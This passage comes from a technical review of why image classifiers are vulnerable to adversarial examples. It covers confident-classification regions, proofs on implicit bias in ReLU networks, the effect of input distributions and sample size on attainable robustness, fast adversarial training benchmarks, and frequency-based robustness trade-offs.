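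| CLIP, photos of scenes, 150,528 values | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and none under attack. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the probability threshold to 0.8.

CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so its results suggest that training on a fixed list of classes is not the only cause of the large sets. A caption of random letters had a set about as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". The comparison with natural images is looser for CLIP, because Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.6 between image and caption. Real photos typically score about 0.3 with simple captions, and noise about 0.25, so the CLIP set contains only images that CLIP scores as much better matches than ordinary photos.

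Almost all the sampled images look like noise to a person. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a network from classifying them as cats, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs for training images.

### Whether the size of these sets causes fragility

Salvatore and colleagues support their claim that such large sets lie close to almost every image with a toy model, in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

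$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the square of the distance by which the image overshoots the ellipsoid in the directions they share. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension. For comparison, two random images are 512 apart on average.

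A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that a limit of 8/255 allows. The model therefore explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but not why attacks can be so small.

The 18 CIFAR-10 networks followed the predicted trend. The squared distance from random noise to the set was about 600 for the networks whose sets had the lowest dimensions and approached zero for those with the highest. Distances from real photos were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them to have smaller sets, and the same link appeared in a selection of ImageNet networks. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of only 80 to 140, and some samples from them were recognisable as those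 animals.

These correlations do not establish that high dimension causes the fragility. Adversarial training could both shrink the sets and move the decision boundaries away from photos without the first change causing the second. A direct test would be to train networks to have smaller sets, without using adversarial examples, and then attack them.

The sampling method also creates part of the correlation. The search starts from random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops once the network is confident. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and their estimated dimension is close to 3,072. The estimated dimension is then partly another measure of how little change the network needs.

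One network fits the strongest version of the claim poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, yet the participation ratios of its sets ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and samples from those sets still looked like noise. A network can evidently be substantially robust on photos and still confidently classify a vast range of meaningless images. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks that hide their gradients, and their sampling failed for one class in each of two robust networks, so the trend may not hold for every design.

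### Using only a small part of the input

A network may leave so many directions free because its answers depend on few of them. Researchers at the University of Iowa have developed this idea since 2019. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), Xie, Yi and colleagues point out that a typical MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten outputs, and argue that such compression makes fragility unavoidable. *Trust but Verify* (2019) argues that compression causes fragility by bringing images closer together, so that a small change to the input can move the compressed version across a decision boundary.

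A simple case shows how much robustness a classifier can lose by ignoring useful inputs. Suppose every value in an image is 0.01 above mid-grey for one class and 0.01 below it for the other. If a classifier adds up all 3,072 deviations from mid-grey, the smallest change to the image that can alter its answer has length 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. If it adds up only ten of them, that length falls to 0.01 × √10, or about 0.03. Both classifiers are always right on unaltered images, so accuracy on those images is no reason to prefer the robust one. The other 3,062 values can also vary freely without affecting the fragile classifier's answer, which would give its classes very large sets of the kind that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

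In February, the University of Iowa (2026) announced a newer mathematical analysis in which researchers found that a network's worst-case robustness can be far below that of an ideal classifier, and that larger inputs can widen the gap. Ziqing Lu, one of its lead authors, said that non-robust features in the data are not the only cause of fragility, because trained networks end up "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features".

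Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because even a robust classifier reduces an image to one label. Robustness depends on which information the classifier uses to choose that label. The compression account is also more compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues than it sounds. In the grey example, if attackers may make changes of length 0.1, the sum of ten values is a useful but non-robust feature, while the sum of all the values is a robust one. The data contain both features, so something about the learner must explain which one it uses.

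### A proof that training can pass over a robust network

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that gradient-based training can make the wrong choice in a setting where a robust network of the same kind exists. Implicit bias is the part of a learner's inductive bias that the training process introduces without anyone having specified it. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

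- The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all points in a cluster belong to the same one of two classes. Each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters.
- The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. Points scatter around them with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. The number of clusters must be small enough for the dimension, for example roughly √d when the standard deviation is 1 and the centres point in random directions.
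- The training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster. It must also stay below a very large upper limit.
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The layer can have any width.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a standard classification loss. At some point it classifies all the training examples correctly with a sufficiently low loss.

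Under these conditions, the trained network almost certainly classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a change to the input of length on the order of √(d/k) reverses almost every answer. Frei and colleagues also constructed a network with one neuron per cluster that is just as accurate and withstands changes of length √d/8. The gap in robustness between the two networks grows with the number of clusters.

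An example with 100 clusters shows why. Their centres are rescaled to length 1 and lie at exact right angles to one another, and the image is at the centre of a positive cluster. A network that adds up the image's match with every positive cluster and subtracts its match with every negative one gives it a score of 1. An attacker can lower the match with each positive cluster by 0.01 and raise the match with each negative one by 0.01. This reduces the score by 100 × 0.01 = 1, to the decision boundary, although the change has a length of only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The same attack hardly affects a classifier that picks the nearest centre, because the match with the right cluster is still 0.99 and no other exceeds 0.01. To fool that classifier, an attacker would have to move the image halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of about 0.71.

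Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU networks remain sensitive to all k cluster directions at once, as the adding-up network is. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow drives the weights towards solutions that meet the conditions for fitting every example by a fixed margin with small weights. Frei and colleagues showed that every such solution generalises well and is fragile. The result therefore holds for any width and does not depend directly on the starting weights, so a larger hidden layer would not help. The damaging direction is also the same, apart from its sign, for all inputs and all networks that training could reach. This agrees with the observation that one perturbation can fool many networks on many images.

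Not every learner is fragile when trained on these data. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, also classifies new examples correctly, but an attacker needs a change of the order of √d to fool it. The fragility on these data therefore comes from training a ReLU network. The proof establishes a possible mechanism, but not how much of real vulnerability it explains, because the proof does not cover deep networks and photos do not form neat clusters at right angles.

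### Changing the activation function

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) traced the problem to the start of training and proposed changing the neurons. If all weights start very small, each neuron first turns towards a weighted mixture of the training examples that activate it. With ReLU, all these examples count equally, so neurons tend to end up pointing towards the average of a whole class.

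Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU multiplies a neuron's output by the cosine of the angle between its input and its weights, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, an example whose cosine with the neuron is 0.8 has a weight of 0.64 in the mixture, while one whose cosine is 0.6 has a weight of 0.36. The neuron turns towards the closer example, which increases that example's weight further, and the neuron typically settles on a single cluster.

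Min and Vidal compared the two activation functions on artificial data with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The neurons that mattered in the ReLU network learned only the two class averages, while those in the network with p = 3 learned all ten cluster centres, and that network was much more robust. For classifiers they wrote down explicitly, they proved that the critical attack length is 1/√K for the one that averages clusters, where K is the number of clusters, and about 0.71 for the one that keeps them apart. It was still partly a conjecture that training would arrive at those classifiers.

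Two later papers supplied most of the missing proof. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent on a ReLU network leads to neurons that represent averages of cluster centres. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that with p above 2, training without adversarial examples finds a classifier nearly as robust as possible for such data. Their proof uses a squared-error loss and requires starting weights that already lean clearly towards particular clusters. Random starting weights do not meet this condition, but training from them also succeeded in experiments. Three models changed without regard to the clusters remained fragile: a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the tanh activation function and a linear classifier.

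Some evidence comes from real images. In 2024, Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell whether an MNIST digit is odd or even, so that each digit is a natural cluster within its class. Robustness rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. But the neurons had not learned the individual digits, so the benefit did not come from exactly the mechanism in the theory. Min and Vidal saw similar gains when they sorted the 256 classes of a photo collection into ten arbitrary groups and trained a two-layer network on features from a network already trained on ImageNet. These experiments do not show whether the activation function would make a deep network robust when trained directly on photos.

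The method still adds an assumption to training, but does so through the neuron's formula rather than extra examples. The method favours functions that treat inputs at wide angles to each other as different kinds of thing, which suits data made of well-separated clusters. Researchers also have to know that a change of architecture suits the problem. In Go, for instance, switching to another type of network did not remove the programs' weakness.

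### Finer labels and other representations

More informative labels can also improve robustness without changing the learner. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network becomes as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor, if it learns to predict each example's cluster instead of only its class. The predicted clusters are then merged into the two original classes. The images stay the same, but averages over a whole class are useless for predicting clusters.

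This approach has worked to some extent with photos. In *Choice of Representation Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 whose 100 fine classes are grouped into broader ones. They trained a network on the fine labels, added up its scores within each broad class, and compared it with the same type of network trained only on the broad labels. The network trained on fine labels made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation limit they tried. They found a similar result on Restricted ImageNet. People had to supply the finer labels, so this improvement too depends on knowledge from outside the original training set.

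Sanyal and colleagues also proved that when some training labels are wrong, the way a learner represents its inputs can determine whether it is robust. In their artificial data, points lie near whole numbers on a line, and the correct label depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. A learner restricted to rules about those digits cannot fit the wrong labels, and it finds the correct rule, which is accurate and robust. Another learner describes one class as a collection of intervals, so it can fit each wrong label by cutting out a tiny interval around that point. It still classifies almost every new point correctly, but at least 10% of points are open to attack, however small the permitted change. Nakkiran saw something similar in a neural network that had fitted wrong labels. Here too, the vulnerability comes from the combination of data and learner.

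### When the data allow a robust classifier

All these remedies require that a robust classifier exist. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that, for classes of equal size, a classifier can be robust to ℓ2 changes of size ε only if most of each class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows.

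The proof uses the fact that in many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies close to its boundary. An input is robustly classified only if every point within ε of it gets the same label, so it must lie at least ε inside the region with that label. But reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.99 leaves only 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, less than one part in ten trillion. Robustly classified inputs must therefore lie within a tiny fraction of the region with their label.

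Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a core that contains 99% of its inputs, and no more than 1% of any class lies within 2ε of another class's core. Then a classifier that labels everything within ε of a core as that core's class, with adjustments where these zones overlap, errs on at most 2% of inputs even after the worst change of size ε. Earlier impossibility results do not rule this out, because they assume that the data are spread out more evenly.

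Sutton and colleagues analysed the opposite case, in which the vulnerability comes from the data. Each class is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. If the two centres are 0.1 apart in 3,072 dimensions, their formulas imply that the most accurate classifier is right at least 98.9% of the time, yet a change of length 0.1 can reverse its answer for at least 98.9% of inputs. No other accurate classifier could be much more robust, because shifting one ball by 0.1 places it exactly on top of the other.

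Photos probably belong with the concentrated data. People recognise them reliably despite small changes, which Pal and colleagues take as a sign that robust classifiers for photos exist. Sanyal and colleagues cite measurements in which the classes of common image collections were well separated in pixel space. But the guarantee from Pal and colleagues is only that a robust classifier exists. They do not show how to find the cores from a finite training set, and Frei and colleagues showed that gradient training can miss a robust solution even when the clusters are far apart.

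### Data, learner or both

The evidence suggests that image classifiers are fragile because of how the training data and the learner interact. On the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, replacing the ReLU network with a nearest-neighbour classifier removes most of the fragility, so the data cannot be its sole cause. Refining the labels while keeping the ReLU network has a similar effect, so the learner is not the sole cause either. The closest comparable experiment on photos is the one by Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt the training sets.

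There is therefore good evidence for the first premise, that data and inductive bias together can lead networks to use brittle patterns, but it is less certain how much each contributes in a large modern network. The proofs that the learner contributes concern networks with a single hidden layer. Salvatore and colleagues measured the regions that deep networks learn but did not isolate why the networks learn them.

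## How the distribution of inputs limits attainable robustness

The best networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by less than three percentage points in clean accuracy, but adversarial training works far better on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST when each pixel value could change by up to 0.3, but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, where the limit was much smaller, at 8/255. One possible reason is that photos of animals and vehicles are more varied than digits. Another is the distribution of pixel values. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found that changing this distribution can greatly change the robustness a network attains, even if the task and labels stay the same.

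### The same task with two different boundaries

Ding and colleagues start with points spread evenly over the unit cube in d dimensions, so each of a point's d coordinates is a random number between 0 and 1. In one version of the task, a point belongs to class 1 if its first coordinate is above 1/2, and in the other, if its coordinates add up to more than d/2. An invertible map can turn the first version into the second by moving each half of the cube onto the matching half. A classifier for the second version can undo this map and apply the first version's rule, so perfect accuracy is possible in both.

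The map does not preserve robustness, because it can move points of different classes closer together. Suppose an attacker may change every value by up to ε. If only the first value matters, the attack succeeds on points whose first value lies within ε of 1/2, so the perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 2ε. If the sum matters, the attacker can push all d values in the same direction, and the robust error is at least

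$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and a limit of 8/255, the robust error is about 6% in the first version and at least 92% in the second.

The proof compares a point's distance from the boundary with the distance an attacker can move it. The distance from the boundary is the gap between the point's sum and d/2, divided by √d. The average square of this distance equals the variance of a single value, which is at most 1/4. The attacker can move a point by ε√d, and by Markov's inequality at most a fraction 1/(4dε²) of points lie further than that from the boundary. The true share of vulnerable points is higher than 92%. The sums have a standard deviation of 16 and the attacker can shift a sum by 96, so fewer than one point in a hundred million is safe.

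### Results for evenly spread data

Ding and colleagues also derived a limit that applies to any accurate classifier, as long as the data are spread evenly. It relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional volume to lie close to any set that fills at least half of the space. In the unit cube, the share of points within a Euclidean distance ε of such a set is at least

$$1-e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$$

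At a distance of 1, this is 95.7% in any number of dimensions. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, a distance of 1 is small, because two random points are typically about 23 apart.

If ten classes of equal size fill the cube, the inputs outside any one class take up 90% of it. A sharper form of the bound implies that at least 99.4% of the cube lies within 0.5 of those inputs. That leaves at most 0.6% of the cube safe, out of the class's 10%, so an attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 can fool a perfectly accurate classifier on at least 94% of inputs. If the data instead fill a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, moving inputs by 0.09 is enough to fool it on at least 97% of them.

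Natural images are not spread evenly through the cube, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. An image drawn uniformly at random from it looks like static. As a counterexample, Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel in the MNIST digit images to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a certification method, raising the perturbation limit to 0.3 during training. The network classified 97.65% of unaltered test images correctly, and the method guaranteed a robust error of at most 3.00%. On ordinary MNIST, the same method could guarantee only a robust error of at most 37.70%, though the network's actual robust error may be lower. The method's results on CIFAR-10 were worse still.

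Other theorems relax the assumption of evenly spread data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, examine one by Shafahi and colleagues. It holds for nearly any classifier and for any class whose probability density never exceeds some number U, where evenly spread data have a density of 1. An input from that class is either misclassified already or open to an attack of Euclidean length ε with probability at least

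$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The bound is useful only if U is moderate. If a class occupies a fraction V of the cube, U must be at least 1/V, so for a tiny V the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated V for real images by enclosing all the images of a class in a box aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For photos of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of roughly $10^{-1067}$. At higher resolutions, the boxes were even smaller relative to the number of dimensions. The exact values depend on data augmentation, because there were only 300 original photos per class and the method needed at least 30,000. But the volumes are so small that the theorem guarantees nothing for such images. They also suggest that natural images meet the condition that Pal and colleagues proved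 necessary for a robust classifier to exist, although nobody has verified that the classes are far enough apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher-resolution images were easier to attack. They scaled three image collections to sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, trained 16 networks at each size, and attacked them. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about sixfold between the smallest and largest food photos, and more than twentyfold when the task was to identify which AI generator had made an image.

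Part of this fall comes from averaging over pixels, since the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. On the food photos, the total Euclidean length of the change the attacker needs rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, but the attacker can spread it more thinly across the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

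### Altering the images but keeping the labels

Pixel values in MNIST are mostly close to 0 or 1, while those in CIFAR-10 are spread across the whole range. Ding and colleagues tested whether this difference affects robustness by spreading out MNIST's values and pushing CIFAR-10's towards 0 and 1. They trained new networks on each altered dataset and tested them on images altered in the same way, so the training and test images had the same distribution.

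Smoothing a digit replaces each pixel with the larger of its original value and the average over a window around it, which gives the strokes soft grey edges. The smoothing level is the width of this window in pixels. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

| MNIST version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
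|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothing 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothing 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothing 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Smoothing 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothing 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
| Smoothing 7 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Smoothing 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes values away from mid-grey. At level p, a value x becomes

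$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, level 8 turns a pixel value of 0.6 into 0.83, and an infinite level rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1. The last column of the next table gives the share of test images on which PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, could not change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

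| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Answers unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| 1.75 | 95.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 2.25 | 94.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
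| 2.5 | 94.8% | 84.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Up to level 16, ordinary training loses only about two percentage points of accuracy, so the images still contain nearly all the information needed for the task. Robust accuracy rises from 43.2% to 79.4% over the same range. At higher levels ordinary training does clearly worse, which suggests that saturation has started to destroy useful information. The robust accuracies come from PGD alone, and a stronger attack might lower some of them. The certificate for rounded MNIST does not depend on the strength of any attack, and it supports the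 same conclusion.

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations, and neither was sufficient. A value already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so saturation leaves the attacker less room. But when they let the attack go outside the valid range, robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. Saturation also moves the classes further apart. To test whether this explained the robustness, they reduced the contrast of original and rounded MNIST until the distances between classes matched those of MNIST at smoothing level 3. Robust accuracy still differed, at 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the original ones and 98.6% on the rounded ones.

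Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images hardly changed clean accuracy after ordinary training, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied considerably. A change of camera or lighting could therefore affect how well a defence works, even if its developers retrain the network on the new images.

Robustness can also be easier to achieve on a harder classification task. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary training gave 92.7% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. After an edge detector reduced the pictures to outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

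### How many examples robustness requires

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from a limited number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples a learner needs for accuracy and for robustness. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

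$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector θ* is the average input of the positive class and has length √d. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so the noise can be much larger than the signal in any single coordinate.

One training example is enough for at least 99% clean accuracy, but robustness to changes of up to ε in each input value can take on the order of ε²√d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. For a fixed ε, the gap therefore grows with √d.

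An example with 10,000 input values shows where the gap comes from. Suppose every entry of θ* is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one positive example can use that example as its weights. A new positive input then scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is 4.1. An attacker who may change each input value by 0.25 can move every value against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by about 10,200, enough to make the classifier wrong on about half of all inputs. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, much of the noise cancels and the average absolute weight falls to 1.17. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,900, and the classifier still gets nearly every input right.

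Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. They assume that θ* is random. With few examples, even the best estimate of θ* is small in every coordinate, so an attacker can subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples. If the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error of any classifier is close to 50%, the same as guessing. A single perturbation per class works against every learner, which could help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

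The result changes if the inputs are binary. In the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, every value is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with a probability slightly above one half. One example is still enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers still need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust.

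MNIST is close to this binary case. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds, it needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. With perturbations limited to 0.1, the thresholds gave nearly the best known robustness without adversarial training. The same change made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST may show only that a defence effectively rounds pixels.

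On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly. In a dataset of more than 600,000 house-number images, accuracy without an attack levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small for standard networks to learn robustness, and researchers have since tested this idea with generated training images. The Gaussian model does not give the number of photos needed, because its constants are unspecified and photos do not follow it.

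Ding and colleagues found that the size of this gap also depends on the inputs. Their network had 90.3% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 training images and 43.2% on the test images, a gap of 47 points. At saturation level 16, with the same number of images, the gap was about 20 points, and it was nearly as large without an attack.

### Defences tuned on one dataset

Developers usually choose a defence's settings on a few standard image datasets. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that these settings can fail badly on other images. They studied fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks and, as Mądry and colleagues found, can leave a network with no robustness against PGD. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, sets in suddenly during training, and researchers have proposed many ways to prevent it.

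Teymourian and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They used the settings each method's developers recommended. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. SORA is their own method.

| Method | How it changes one-step training | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
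|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | Starts the attack from a random point | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | Penalises gradients that change direction near an image | 42.5% | 0.8% |
| ZeroGrad | Leaves values with small gradients unchanged | 43.1% | 1.2% |
| N-FGSM | Adds stronger noise before the attack | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| AAER | Penalises attacks that lower the loss | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| NuAT | Penalises changes in the network's outputs | 45.9% | 10.4% |
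| MultiGrad | Changes only values on which several random starts agree | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Free AT | Reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights | 42.2% | 31.6% |
| SORA | Adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss | 43.8% | 35.5% |

The nine methods are less than four percentage points apart on CIFAR-10. NuAT ranks highest there but reaches only 10.4% on PathMNIST, while Free AT, which ranks lowest on CIFAR-10, reaches 31.6% on PathMNIST.

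Retuning helped some methods but not others. Under PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, the best of five GradAlign settings reached 8.7% accuracy on PathMNIST, and the best ZeroGrad setting reached 16.4%. Halving the step size of N-FGSM raised its accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. Retuning for each dataset also uses up much of the time that fast training was meant to save.

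The comparison somewhat favours SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its three settings using PathMNIST. CIFAR-10 was too easy for the choice to matter. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM did better than SORA, reaching 16.6% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 14.3%. The older methods collapse on PathMNIST regardless of how well SORA does. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this collapse to finer textures, classes that lie closer together and unequal class sizes, but they did not test these causes separately.

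A robust accuracy score therefore applies to a specific combination of defence, dataset and perturbation limit. Good results on several very different datasets with the same settings are much better evidence for a defence than a small lead on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit also has to suit the images. Teymourian and colleagues lowered it to 3/255 for greyscale kidney-cell images because larger changes would have been visible and might have altered the correct label.

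Differences in training can also distort comparisons on a single dataset. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, note that published results for fast methods often come from different architectures, training schedules and amounts of extra data. They retrained more than twenty methods under identical conditions, without additional or synthetic images.

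## Robustness to one kind of distortion and weakness to others

Robust accuracy depends on both the images and the alterations made to them. The third premise of the argument is that a defence protects mainly against alterations similar to those it added to training. Testing this requires choosing a measure of similarity beforehand. Otherwise, one could call any two alterations similar whenever robustness carried over from one to the other. Researchers have tried spatial frequency as the measure for everyday distortions such as noise and fog. For attacks, they compare different perturbation sets, or different ways of searching the same set.

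### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of stripes that fit across the image. In a CIFAR-10 photo, the lowest-frequency patterns change gradually from light to dark over the whole width, while the highest-frequency ones alternate from one pixel to the next. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies make up sharp edges, fine texture and grain. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each pattern is, and a filter can then remove some of them. A low-pass filter keeps only low frequencies, which blurs the photo, while a high-pass filter keeps only fine detail.

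Low frequencies dominate natural photos. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it contains relatively more high frequencies than a photo. Blur mainly affects high frequencies because it removes fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel the same proportion of the way towards the average grey, so the change is a fainter, inverted copy of the photo, with the same mix of mostly low frequencies.

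Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photos. Severe low-pass filtering made the photos look like simple blobs of colour, yet a network still classified more than 30% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Severe high-pass filtering left images that were nearly invisible to people, but accuracy could exceed 50%. These results support the first premise by showing that patterns people can hardly see predict labels.

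### How noise and adversarial training shift the weakness

Yin and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 common distortions at five severities each. They trained one network on images with added Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), one with adversarial training, and one with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations. The table gives accuracy averaged over the severities for some of the distortions, with AutoAugment in the last column.

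| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
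| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| All 15 distortions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Noise training and adversarial training both improved accuracy on noise, compression and several kinds of blur, but reduced it on fog, contrast and brightness. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin and colleagues' own results, average accuracy on contrast changes fell much less, from 82.3% to 77.0%. Their adversarially trained network was also nine points less accurate on unaltered images, so its general loss of accuracy could explain the whole fall on contrast, but not all of the 17-point fall on fog.

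To find out which frequencies matter, Yin and colleagues added stripes of a single frequency and direction to 1,000 test images and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every wave pattern, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and plotted the error rates as a heat map. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with noise or adversarially were far more robust at high frequencies, but the range of very low frequencies in which they made few errors was smaller.

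Two further tests gave results consistent with the heat maps. The ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks on random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better on high-frequency noise. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with a low-pass filter in front of it, which forces it to rely on low frequencies without added examples. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and fell from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, much the same pattern as with noise training.

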